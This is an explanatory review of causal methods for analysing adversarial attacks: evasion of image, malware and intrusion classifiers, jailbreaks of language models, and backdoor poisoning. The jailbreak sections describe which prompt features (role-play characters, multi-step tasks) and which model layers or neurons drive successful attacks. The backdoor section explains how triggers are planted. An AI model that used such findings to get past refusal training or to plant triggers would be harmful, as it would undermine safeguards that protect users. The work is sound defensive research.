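| A | 3 | Allow |
| B | 3 | Allow |
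| C | −1 | Allow |
| A and B | 6 | Block |
| A, B and C | 5 | Block |

Restoring any one of the changed features leaves the decision the same, so each has a single-feature effect of 0. The test therefore can't distinguish A, whose change alone would have made the attack succeed, from C, whose change made the attack harder. Restoring A and B together undoes the attack.

The analyst could instead start from the original program and insert one change at a time. Inserting A alone lowers the score to 2, which shows that A is enough. But this test misses changes that work only in combination. If A and B each lowered the score by 1, inserting either alone would leave the program blocked, although inserting both would get it through. Both tests fail when any two of three changes are enough, because neither restoring one nor inserting one changes the outcome.

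### Redundant causes

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with examples such as two people who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, when either match alone would have burned it down. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined an actual cause in a way that covers such cases. For a feature to count as a cause of an attack's success, restoring it must undo the attack after the analyst has restored some of the others. Restoring those others, or any part of them, must not undo the attack by itself. A cause must also contain no unnecessary parts.

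In the example, putting B back leaves the program allowed, and then putting A back gets it blocked, so A is a cause. B is a cause by the same reasoning. C is not a cause, whatever is put back before it, because putting C back only lowers the score. In 2015 Halpern proposed a revised definition, under which the other variables may only be held at the values they actually had. Under this definition, the cause is the pair A and B, and each library is part of it. Both definitions would give an analyst the same list of features.

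Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure called the degree of responsibility. A feature's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other features the analyst must restore before restoring this one undoes the attack. A and B each get 1/2, C gets 0, and a feature whose restoration undoes the attack by itself gets 1.

Computing this exactly may require trying every combination of changes. Ten added keywords have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty have over a million, and an attack on a photograph can change every pixel. In *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), Chockler, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun approximate the answer for image classifiers:

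1. Divide the image into a few large regions.
2. Mask combinations of regions and work out each region's responsibility for the label.
3. Subdivide the regions that have some responsibility and repeat.
4. Start again with different random divisions, and average the results to rank the pixels.
5. Starting from a fully masked image, uncover pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again.

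One method searches an image by masking regions of it, and the pixels left uncovered explain the label. It was designed to explain ordinary labels, especially when something hides part of the object. An analyst with both the original and attacked versions of an image could run the same search by restoring regions of the attacked image to their original pixels instead of masking them.

### Malware and network traffic

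In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) measured how often the features an attacker changed also explain the evasion. One of their datasets, CuckooTrace, describes 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, using 1,549 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program loaded a particular library when it ran. The attack added features to a malicious program's description until the model labelled it benign, without checking that a working program could have that combination of features. They also attacked two models trained on EMBER, a malware dataset whose features come from inspecting programs without running them, and one model that classified handwritten digits.

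Each of the malware models' predictions was explained with a method called LIME. It makes many copies of the attacked input with random features set to 0, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results. A feature's weight in the formula indicates which label it favours. In CuckooTrace, the attack only turned 0s into 1s, so setting a changed feature to 0 restores it. LIME therefore restores changes in many random combinations and can assign weight to redundant ones. But it also deletes features the attacker never touched, and a linear formula can't express that one feature matters only when another is absent.

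| Model | Samples in which most changes favoured a wrong label | Average share of changes that favoured the true label |
|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| EMBER, neural network | 96.7% | 4.9% |
| Digits, neural network | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 55% | 36% |

Amich and Eshete warn that an attack's success rate can be misleading when 45% of its samples correlate only loosely with the changes made to them. Those changes, taken together, must still have caused the evasions, because they are the only difference between the program the model caught and the one it let through. The percentages don't measure the size of each change's effect, and one change with a large effect can outweigh ten that backfire. But the percentages suggest that a list of changed features is a poor guide to which ones mattered.

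Amich and Eshete also tested the explanations by repeating the attacks and changing only features that, according to the explanations, supported the true label. The models' accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 percentage points on average, and to zero for four of the five CuckooTrace models. Meaningless weights would not have helped the attacker like this. For the random forest, however, 51.3% of changes still seemed to favour the true label even though every attack succeeded. Amich and Eshete suspect that LIME's linear formula is less accurate for complex models such as random forests.

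Without a list of changes, an analyst can look for the smallest correction to the input that makes the classifier give the correct label. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, did this for classifiers that label network connections as normal, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a computer with traffic) or probes for weaknesses. They used a search for counterfactual explanations, with the correct label as the desired output. The user can weight changes to each feature differently, and every feature must stay within its range in the training data.

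Some normal connections were misclassified as denial-of-service attacks, and all of them had lasted zero seconds. To correct the classification, the search lengthened the connections, increased successful logins and reduced the number of connections to the same host. When the search could also change categorical features, it changed the type of service in almost every record but never the protocol. Denial-of-service attacks misclassified as normal had low error rates and many successful logins. All of this fits what a human expert would find suspicious.

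These were ordinary mistakes on records that nobody had crafted to fool the classifier. On a crafted record, the search would find the smallest change that restores the correct label, which need not reverse what the attacker did and could involve a feature the attacker never touched. The explanation may also contain little information about the individual record. For a linear classifier, when changes to every feature count equally, the smallest correction always points along the difference between the two classes' weights. All records confused between the same two classes then get the same ranking of features, unless a range limit or a third class alters the correction.

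### Masking pixels

Someone who receives a suspicious photograph rarely has the original. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, therefore black out the pixels that contribute most to the label and see whether it changes. They measure each pixel's contribution, or attribution, by a method called integrated gradients:

attribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂_i M(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

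Here x is the image, x′ is a black image, M is the model's output and ∂_i is its gradient with respect to pixel i. The formula adds up the gradient as the black image fades into the real one.

This helps with redundant features. Suppose the output is a + b but can't exceed 1, and the image has a = 1 and b = 1. Slightly lowering either value doesn't change the output, so the gradient at the image itself is 0 for both. Along the path from black, the gradient for each is 1 until the image is half faded in and 0 after that, so each feature gets an attribution of 1/2.

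The test then has three steps:

1. Keep the pixels with positive attributions and sort them.
2. Black out a chosen share from the top of the list.
3. Run the model again, and treat the image as attacked if the label changes.

Masking the top pixels all at once also avoids the problem with testing them one at a time. Jha and colleagues prove that if masking some of these pixels changes the label, masking all of them does too. The proof assumes that revealing a pixel with a positive attribution never counts against the label, which needn't be true of a real network.

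The results below are for ImageNet photographs with the top 0.4% masked. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks search for a very small change that will fool the model. A patch is a visible, sticker-like image placed on the photograph.

| Images | Label changed after masking |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| PGD | 71% |
| Fast gradient sign method, three strengths | 71–76% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97% |
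| Patches showing a banana, a toaster or a baseball | 98.1–99.7% |

On handwritten digits, masking the top 20% changed the label of 19% of clean images and of 53–72% of attacked ones.

The test raises too many false alarms to work well as a detector. If 1% of incoming photographs had undergone a PGD attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. It is more useful for locating a patch, since most of the masked pixels were inside the patch.

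For the other attacks, a changed label is weaker evidence that the masked pixels made the attack succeed. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner tend to move an image only just across the boundary between two labels, so almost any disturbance might move it back. Blacking out the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the effect depends on which pixels are masked. Counting only the cases in which the correct label returned would also help, because a change from one wrong label to another doesn't undo the attack.

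### Removing filters

An analyst can also intervene inside the network. A convolutional network consists largely of filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and measures how much the probability of the network's chosen label drops. Debbi calls a filter causal if removing it lowers that probability. The definition draws on Halpern and Pearl, but it can't detect redundant causes because it leaves all the other filters in place.

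For comparison, Debbi picks a prototype for each class, the image that the network assigns to that class with the most confidence. Any of four signs can mark an image as attacked:

- Few or none of its filters have a positive effect.
- Its filters' effects correlate poorly with those in the prototype of the predicted class.
- Too few of its filters have an effect of exactly zero.
- Its most influential filters don't overlap with the prototype's.

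Debbi computed the main detection rates from the correlations. In the table, BIM is an iterative attack much like PGD, and Square is an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

| Images flagged as attacked | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8% | 10.1% |
| BIM, targeted | 100% | 88.4% |
| PGD, targeted | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| PGD, untargeted | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| Square | 66.0% | 79.3% |

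The other tests have narrower uses. Counting filters with zero effect worked only on CIFAR-10. In one version of the overlap test, only 1,400 of 6,000 clean ImageNet photographs shared influential filters with their prototypes, so the test would have flagged the other 77%.

The detection rates also include attacks that failed. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD produced the target label for 709 of 10,000 images, but the correlation test flagged 8,628. In at least 7,919 of those, the attack had missed its target. The test mostly detects that an image was perturbed, which is useful for a detector but does little to explain why some perturbations succeed.

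The perfect score against BIM on ImageNet has a similar problem. Removing any single filter had no effect on those images, and Debbi concludes that they contain no causal features. But the network still labeled each image, and everything it used to do so passed through its last convolutional layer. More likely, the filters are redundant, so the rest can support the label when one is removed. Suppose there are two labels, and one leads by 20 points in the scores that the network converts to probabilities. Its probability is then about 0.999999998, and removing a filter that contributes 5 points to the lead lowers it by only about 0.0000003. With a lead of 2, removing a filter that contributes just 1 point lowers the probability by 0.15. A strong attack can thus make every filter look irrelevant by making the network extremely confident. PGD images showed the same pattern once Debbi raised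 the permitted change per pixel from 8 levels to 16.

### Comparing the network's activity

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, look at activity throughout the network. Their method borrows from security analysts, who trace an intrusion by drawing a graph of the programs and files involved:

1. For many clean and attacked inputs, record which neurons are active, how strongly, and the connections between them.
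2. Compare how often and how strongly each neuron is active in the two groups.
3. Train a second network to tell the two groups' graphs apart, and find which neurons and connections it relies on.
4. Set neurons that are active only under attack to zero, and move other suspicious neurons to a value typical of clean inputs.
5. Keep a reset if it raises accuracy on attacked inputs by more than it lowers accuracy on clean ones.

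The second network could tell the groups apart with 99% accuracy. That alone doesn't identify the cause of the errors, because an attack can change a neuron's activity without affecting the label. Resetting neurons provides causal evidence. On a digit classifier, resets raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 74.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 97.7% to 97.0%. On a malware detector trained on EMBER, they raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to over 80%, and resets in the first layer alone raised it to 77%. In a larger network for CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 3.1% to 63.3%, but the researchers used a separate detector to choose which inputs needed resets.

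Which neurons matter seems to depend on the attack. On the digit classifier, neuron resets chosen with PGD raised accuracy under the Square attack only from 38.4% to 39.3%. Resets chosen with the Square attack left accuracy under PGD at 5.9%.

Redundancy can also make the list of neurons incomplete. Ben Hmida and colleagues first score each reset on its own and ignore any that scores zero or less. If either of two neurons could make the attack succeed alone, resetting just one would have no effect, so the method would discard both. The typical clean value is also a summary over many inputs, but a counterfactual for one attacked image would need the activity from that same image before the attack. The experiments therefore show that a set of resets helps in general, but they don't establish what caused a particular error.

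### An instrument inside the network

A hidden common cause can distort any comparison between features and labels. Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, as Gorton and Lewis tried to do with sparsity. For example, ability may affect both schooling and earnings, so David Card used the distance people lived from a college to estimate the effect of schooling on earnings. If living near a college added half a year of schooling and $1,000 in earnings, a full year of schooling would add $2,000.

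An instrument must be related to the supposed cause (relevance), it can affect the outcome only through that cause (exclusion), and it must be independent of the hidden common causes (unconfoundedness).

*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) applies instrumental variables to adversarially trained image classifiers. Let F_nat be the activations that a clean image produces in the last convolutional layer, and F_adv those of its attacked version. The instrument is the difference, Z = F_adv − F_nat, and the supposed cause is F_adv. The outcome is a set of "causal features" that would still lead the network to the correct label. Nobody can observe these features, so training uses the correct label in their place.

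Two small networks then compete. The hypothesis model h takes a change in the activations and produces a corrected one, which should lead to the right label when added to F_nat. The test function g distorts Z to make h fail. In simplified form, they solve

minimise over h, maximise over g: E[error of h(g(Z)) · g(Z)] − |E[Z − g(Z)]|²

The rest of the classifier converts both factors in the first term into log-probabilities of the labels. The last term keeps g's distortions close to the changes that real attacks produce.

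The corrected activations, F_nat + h(Z), gave much higher accuracy than F_adv. But h could have achieved this by always producing zero, because the sum would then be F_nat and the network would do as well as it does on clean images. High accuracy shows that h can cancel an attack, but not that it identifies the features responsible. Kim and colleagues point out that h needs the clean image, so it can't protect a deployed classifier directly. They used its output as an additional guide in adversarial training, which raised one network's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 44.8% to 47.9%.

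The instrument Z meets the relevance condition by construction, because F_adv is the sum of F_nat and Z. The measured correlations between Z and F_adv ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

To check exclusion, they fed Z alone into the rest of the network. The network got 0.0% of labels right on every dataset, and they concluded that Z does not directly affect the outcome. But random guessing would get about 10% of CIFAR-10's labels right. To be wrong every time, the network needs information about the correct label, and Z evidently points away from that label. If the outcome is the network's prediction, exclusion holds simply because the later layers receive only F_adv. If the outcome is the correct label, there is no effect to estimate, because an attack leaves the correct label unchanged.

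Unconfoundedness is the hardest condition to meet. The perturbation depends on the image, so anything in the image that misleads the network can also influence Z. The same problem would arise if families with abler children had moved closer to colleges. Kim and colleagues defend this condition by noting that adversarially trained networks withstand some attacks, but this robustness doesn't make Z independent of the hidden causes.

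A linear example shows how much this can matter. Let U be a hidden common cause, with

T := Z + U and Y := T + 2U

so the true effect of T on Y is 1. An instrumental-variable estimate divides the covariance of Z and Y by the covariance of Z and T. If Z is independent of U, the estimate is exactly 1. If instead Z := N + U, where N and U are independent with variance 1, the estimate is 5/3, or about 1.67. Ordinary regression, which uses no instrument, gives 1.8.

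## What has causal analysis shown about prompt attacks on language models?

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. It resembles malware evasion, since the attacker changes how the request is presented but keeps it harmful. But text has no natural equivalent of a small change per pixel. The model also outputs free text instead of a label, so researchers need a way to judge whether an answer is harmful, and they often use another language model.

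An analyst can look for the cause in the prompt or in the model. Candidates in the prompt include its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads) and broader features such as its length or tone. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each with thousands of neurons. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, treat this network as a structural causal model in which each layer's values depend on the layer before. An analyst who has the model's weights knows every equation and can set any variable, but it is hard to find out which variables matter and what they represent.

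### Replacing one token at a time

Zhao and colleagues took successful jailbreaks, replaced each token in turn with meaningless padding, and ran the model again. The effect of token x_i in prompt x is

effect = |judge(x) − judge(x | do(x_i = padding))|

where judge(x) is 1 if GPT-4o rates the model's answer as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. They call this an average causal effect, but for a single prompt it is a counterfactual that can only be 0 or 1. It becomes an average when they take the mean over all the prompts that contain the token.

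The researchers tested two kinds of attack, with 500 prompts of each. In the first, an optimisation algorithm extends the request with a suffix that often looks like gibberish. In the second, the whole prompt is fluent text. All the attacks had succeeded before the replacements.

| Model | Optimised suffixes that still succeeded | Fluent prompts that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.6% | 72.0% |
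| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 68.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that optimised suffixes depend on a few particular tokens, while fluent prompts work through their overall meaning.

The size of the drop is misleading, because an attack counted as stopped if any one of the replacements worked. A prompt with 40 tokens therefore had 40 chances to be stopped. If each replacement had an independent 3% chance of disrupting the answer for any reason, about 70% of such prompts would count as stopped. The figures also don't show how well a defence would work, because a defender wouldn't know in advance which token to replace. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is better evidence, since the same rule applied to both. If the fluent prompts were longer, they had more chances to be stopped, and the true difference is larger.

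Some replacements also change something other than the attack. In the optimised attacks on Llama 2, the tokens with the largest average effects, close to 0.7, included markers the attacker didn't add, which enclose every user's message. Replacing a word in the request itself can also lead to a harmless answer because the model can no longer tell what the user wants. Replacing only the attacker's additions and counting only refusals would be more informative.

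In the fluent attacks, no token had an average effect above 0.15. The attacks may still depend on particular words, because replacing one token at a time misses redundant causes.

### Switching off parts of the model

To study the model's own parts, Zhao and colleagues used plainly harmful requests with no attack attached, all of which the models refused, and looked for parts whose removal ended the refusals. Removing some block of consecutive layers ended the refusal for 91–93% of requests, where a request again counted if any block worked. This is evidence about what refusal depends on, but it doesn't establish that jailbreaks succeed by disabling the same parts, since no jailbreak was involved.

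Testing every neuron separately would have taken too long, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each layer to predict from the neurons' activity whether a prompt was harmful or benign. They then selected the neurons with unusually large weights. This selection is correlational. The harmful and benign prompts differed in topic as well as in whether the model refused them, so a neuron that responds to any mention of crime could get a large weight even if refusal didn't depend on it.

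Switching off all the selected neurons together ended 47–58% of refusals. This is evidence that the group as a whole causally affects refusal, though some neurons in it may contribute nothing. Zhao and colleagues also infer that only 1–2% of neurons causally influence safety, but this share mostly reflects their choice of cut-off. About 1.2% of values drawn from a normal distribution would pass that cut-off by chance, and 1.88% and 0.88% of neurons passed it in the two layers they illustrate.

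The main text reports no control in which the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or layers, were switched off for comparison. Such a control would be needed to show that the selected neurons are special. One result partly makes up for its absence. In Llama 2, switching off the selected neurons in a group of late layers ended only 0.4% of refusals, compared with 10.8% for an equally large group of early layers, so switching off a small share of neurons evidently isn't enough to end refusals in every part of the model. But randomly chosen neurons in the early layers might have had as much effect as the selected ones.

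An answer counted only if GPT-4o rated it as harmful. This rules out the possibility that the model stopped refusing merely because it was too damaged to produce anything but nonsense.

### Detecting attacks from the model's activity

Zhao and colleagues next trained classifiers to recognise jailbreaks from measurements of this kind. Two of their detectors intervene by replacing tokens or removing layers, then record how the model's scores for its first output token change. The other three only read the model's activity as it processes the prompt. The table gives the range of F1 scores across three models and four kinds of jailbreak. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Half the test prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

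| What the detector measures | Does it intervene? | F1 score | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from neuron activity in each layer | No | 0.977–0.997 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Distance from typical benign and harmful activity | No | 0.946–0.992 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Similarity of successive layers | No | 0.746–0.978 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Effect of removing layers | Yes | 0.712–0.923 | 1.92–2.85 |
| Effect of replacing tokens | Yes | 0.430–0.881 | 2.87–4.37 |

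Zhao and colleagues present these as results for causal features, but the two best detectors use no interventions. They rely on correlations between activity and harmfulness, which is reasonable because a detector needs only a reliable sign of an attack. The token-based detector does worst partly because prompts vary in length, so it receives summary statistics such as the mean and spread of the effects. Those statistics can hide a single token that is responsible for the attack.

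The high scores may also come partly from the choice of prompts. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions and the attacks all contained openly harmful requests, so a detector could do well by recognising dangerous topics. A harder test would include innocent questions about dangerous subjects and harmless requests in strange formats. The classifiers transferred to two kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data, but all four kinds were built from the same 500 harmful requests, so many of those requests had probably appeared in the training data in a different jailbreak format.

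### A causal graph of prompt features

A single token is too small a unit for most people to accept as an explanation. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for causes among features that a person can recognise. They combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful queries and ran the resulting 5,000 prompts on seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They recorded 37 features, such as the number of steps in the task, the variety of the vocabulary, and whether the prompt gives the model an admirable character to play. They measured some of these with simple programs and used GPT-4o to rate others, such as tone.

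A language model also sorted the answers into five overlapping types: harmful, warning, refusal, guidance and neutral. Only a harmful answer counted as a successful attack. The model's instructions were to apply Chinese laws and values and to be sensitive to political figures and events. Different instructions would have changed how it classified some answers, which might have changed the graph.

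Pan and colleagues learned the graph with a neural network that searches for a loop-free set of arrows from which it can reconstruct the data. The data included the recorded features and a language model's internal representation of each prompt. The learned graph had 213 arrows among the 42 variables.

Pan and colleagues set some of the structure themselves by allowing only 628 of 1,764 possible arrows. Features could affect the answer, but a feature of one family of attacks could not affect a feature of another. Within a family, arrows could run only from broad types to specific techniques. Ruling out arrows from the answer back to the prompt is sensible because the prompt came first. The arrows from types to techniques are harder to interpret because a technique belongs to a type by definition, and being a dog, for example, doesn't cause an animal to be a spaniel.

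The lists of direct causes are also hard to use as explanations. The five most frequent causes of harmful answers include the number of task steps, an admirable character and a background task. The list for answers with warnings is identical. The background task appears in the lists for all five types of answer, including refusals, and the lists don't show whether a feature makes an answer more or less likely.

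### What the shuffling test can show

To check the graph, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data so that features no longer matched the models' responses, then learned a second graph. It had 78 arrows, while the first had 213. The two graphs differed by 135 arrows, which is 213 minus 78, so every arrow in the second graph must also be in the first.

They take the drop as proof that the original graph captures real causal links and not spurious correlations, but it only suggests that most of the arrows depend on patterns in the data. Shuffling destroys every association between features and responses, including those due to confounding. In the kidney-stone exercise, shuffling the recovery records would erase treatment B's apparent advantage, which came from confounding.

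Some of the 78 surviving arrows may link features to one another, since shuffling the responses leaves those relations intact. Others may be products of the method or of the restrictions on arrows. We can't tell which are which from the number of arrows alone.

Pan and colleagues also ran two standard algorithms for learning causal graphs, which found 174 and 381 arrows. Their own graph includes every arrow in the smaller graph, and all of its arrows appear in the larger one. This agreement suggests that the computation was sound, but all three methods used the same data and restrictions, so a confounder could have biased all three results.

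Finally, they used the graph to strengthen attacks, with some success. However, the controls they report only added filler of similar length and didn't alter features outside the graph.

### Thirty-five thousand attempts or one hundred templates?

The dataset is effectively smaller than its number of attempts, because many of the features describe the template and not the query. For example, the program that measures vocabulary runs on the template with a placeholder in place of the query. If the template determines all 37 features, the dataset contains at most 100 different combinations of features, each repeated at least 350 times (50 queries on seven models).

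How much the repetition matters depends on how similarly the attempts with one template turn out. If the outcomes of two such attempts have a correlation of ρ, the 35,000 attempts are worth about

35,000 / (1 + 349ρ)

independent ones for estimating the effect of a template's features. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 975. If a template either always works or never does, ρ is 1 and there are 100 independent cases. Pan and colleagues don't report the correlation. Some features may vary with the query as well, such as whether the finished prompt contains an opinion, and those would have more independent cases.

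One strength of the design is that it tested every template with every query on every model, so neither a difficult query nor a weak model can confound the effects of a template's features. The remaining confounders are other properties of the templates. For example, if the templates with many steps were also the ones their writers had revised most carefully, the analysis would attribute the effect of the careful writing to the number of steps. Testing each template on more queries wouldn't fix this.

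The way people collect templates could create further correlations between the templates' features. Some of the 100 came from public sources, and people are more likely to share a template that works. Success is then a collider, like the mail filter's quarantine folder, so unrelated features can correlate among the shared templates.

Pan and colleagues divided the attempts into training and validation sets by type of answer and report no test on templates kept out of training. With about 300 training attempts per template, their classifier could have reached its F1 score of 0.81 partly by recognising templates it had already seen. Holding out whole templates would show whether it had learned anything about features. Even better would be an experiment in which a researcher changes one feature of a template at random, keeps the query and the model the same, and compares the answers.

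One defense is a model trained to restate the real request hidden in a complicated prompt. Its restatements overlapped more with reference answers than those of a version without the causal graph, scoring 21.7 against 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. The graph's contribution is unclear, however, because the paper's main text describes the model as receiving the graph with the prompt, but according to the appendix, the training input included only the prompt.

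### Three features in four attacks

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried to undo successful attacks from inside the model. They worked with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 30 pairs of prompts. Each pair consisted of a harmless prompt and an attack, which often started from the same everyday topic. Their method had four steps:

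1. For each of the first six layers, train a transcoder, a small network that reproduces part of the layer's output using a few of 4,096 features.
2. Find the features that are active under attack but have no counterpart in the harmless prompt.
3. Set the three most active of these to zero and run the model again.
4. Check whether the reply now contains refusal language.

Four of the 30 attacks had succeeded, and zeroing the three features restored refusal in none of them.

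Four cases can't establish much, because an intervention that worked on half of all successful attacks would still fail on all four about one time in sixteen. The success check was also crude, because the model generated only ten tokens. One of the four "successful" replies began by describing the model as responsible and ethical, which sounds like the start of a refusal. Wagle and colleagues say that longer versions of the replies gave technical content.

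They attribute the failure mainly to redundancy. The three zeroed features accounted for only about 15% of the activity that emerged under attack, so the rest could have kept the attack going. They also say that removing features seemed to make related ones more active, but don't show that analysis.

One of their cases doesn't fit this explanation well. They counted only three emerged features in that attack, so zeroing the top three should have removed them all. Because the refusal still didn't return, something other than those features must have sustained the attack.

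The cause could lie in the part of the computation that the transcoders miss. To keep the model working, Wagle and colleagues add back whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Without this correction, the model's predictions were very different from the original ones. Their divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, rose from 0.0014 to 46.96. Much of what the layers do is evidently outside the named features, so zeroing those features may leave it untouched. The cause could also lie in later layers, or in safety features that the attack had weakened, which zeroing can't restore.

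Another possible explanation is that the researchers chose the wrong features. They selected features by how active they were, and concede that a very active feature may have little effect on the output. Comparing the attack with a harmless prompt makes this mistake more likely. The harmless prompt doesn't contain the harmful request, so a feature that appears only under attack may represent the dangerous subject and have nothing to do with how the attack got past the refusal. Comparing the attack with the same request asked plainly would remove that difference.

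Zeroing more features at once could help separate these explanations. If the emerged features are redundant, zeroing all of them should restore refusal even though zeroing three does not. If they are the wrong features, zeroing all of them should have no more effect than zeroing the same number of other features.

Wagle and colleagues were better able to predict which attacks would work. They measured path rerouting, which is how much an attack changes the strongest paths of influence through the network. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with attack success, while three simpler measures, including the number of suppressed features, had no significant correlation. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks route around safety mechanisms instead of turning them off.

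This result is fragile. Extending the analysis from six layers to sixteen reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer significant. The paper attributes this to poor transcoders in some of those layers, including layers 3 and 5. But the original analysis also included these two layers, and their transcoders captured only 21% and 44% of the variation in the layers' output. The measure was also zero for all 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, because the two prompts in each pair shared almost no features that could be connected into paths. The correlation is also observational, since the study did not test whether blocking the new paths would make the attacks fail.

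An analyst could instead choose features by their effect on the answer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LOCA, a method that looks for a minimal set of changes to a model's internal representations that makes it refuse a jailbreak it would otherwise have answered. LOCA explains one attack at a time because different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and the same jailbreak may work for requests about violence but not for requests about cyberattacks. The evaluation, on Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models, pairs each harmful request with a jailbroken version that asks for the same thing.

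Even a small set of changes can restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did, for example by strengthening a general tendency to refuse. An analyst could test for this by making the same changes while the model answers harmless questions. If the model refused those too, the changes would be weak evidence about why that particular jailbreak had worked.

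## Can causal models explain backdoors and privacy attacks?

A backdoor attack begins before training ends, whereas a jailbreak works on a finished model. The attacker adds poisoned training examples that teach the model to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. For example, the attacker might paste a small white square into some training photographs and label all of those "dog". The trained model still classifies ordinary photographs correctly, so its owner notices nothing, but it labels a photograph of a turtle "dog" if the square is there. The attack's success rate is the share of test images from other classes that get the attacker's label when they contain the trigger.

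In causal inference, a "backdoor path" between X and Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X. The term is unrelated to backdoor attacks. In the kidney-stone exercise, treatment ← stone size → recovery is a backdoor path. Weighting each stone size by its share among all patients blocks the path, and statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. The "backdoor method" that Liu and colleagues list among the tools of causal inference is likewise unrelated to hidden triggers.

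### The attacker as a common cause

*Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a backdoor attack opens a backdoor path in the causal graph. The paper's graph has the arrows X → Y, B → X and B → Y, where X is the image, Y is its label and B indicates whether the attacker poisoned the example. Poisoning adds the trigger to the image and changes the label, so B is a confounder. This confounder is better established than those other researchers have proposed for ordinary photographs, because the attacker put it there.

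Backdoor adjustment would estimate the effect of the image on the label as

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_b P(Y | x, b) · P(b)

Zhang and colleagues reject this approach because the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned. The formula would also be of little use to a defender who did know. Let x be an image of a turtle with the trigger. The term for b = 0 requires the labels of unpoisoned images that contain the trigger, and there are none. Even if the defender correctly assumes that those labels would be "turtle", the formula gives "dog" a probability of 10% when 10% of the data is poisoned, because it averages over poisoned and clean examples. The defender wants to know what the labels would be without any poisoning, do(B = 0), and could find out by deleting the poisoned examples.

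The graph also doesn't fit clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes no labels and typically adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class. The label then determines which images the attacker poisons, so the arrows run Y → B → X and B is not a common cause. One such attack, SIG, succeeded 99.3% of the time against an undefended model trained on CIFAR-10. In both kinds of attack, the trigger predicts the label during training but not afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call learning such an easy correlation a shortcut, and their graph adds little to that explanation of why backdoors work.

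### Training one network to avoid another's mistakes

Their defence, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), trains two networks on the poisoned data:

1. Train network f_B for only a few epochs (passes through the data), then freeze it. By then it has learned the backdoor but has not finished learning the real classes.
2. Train network f_C in full, giving less weight to examples that f_B already gets right.
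3. During this training, penalise f_C if its internal representation of an image is statistically related to f_B's.
4. Discard f_B and use f_C.

The weight of an example is

w = loss of f_B / (loss of f_B + loss of f_C)

If a poisoned image has a loss of 0.01 under f_B and 1 under f_C, its weight is about 0.01. A clean image with a loss of 1 under both networks has a weight of 0.5, so it counts about 50 times as much.

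Zhang and colleagues tested CBD against six attacks, four of them on ImageNet, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives averages and includes DBD, the most effective of the five other defences they tested.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DBD | Attack success, CBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
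| Traffic signs | 99.7% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 85.7% | 87.9% |

These are good results, but they don't show that f_C has learned causal features. The method separates what a network learns quickly from what it learns slowly, so it works if the network learns the backdoor faster than the real features. That premise comes from an earlier defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which didn't use causal inference. A real feature that is easy to learn would also be given less weight, and Zhang and colleagues concede that f_B may capture some causal relations. CBD did worse than usual against WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that f_B has more trouble learning such a subtle trigger.

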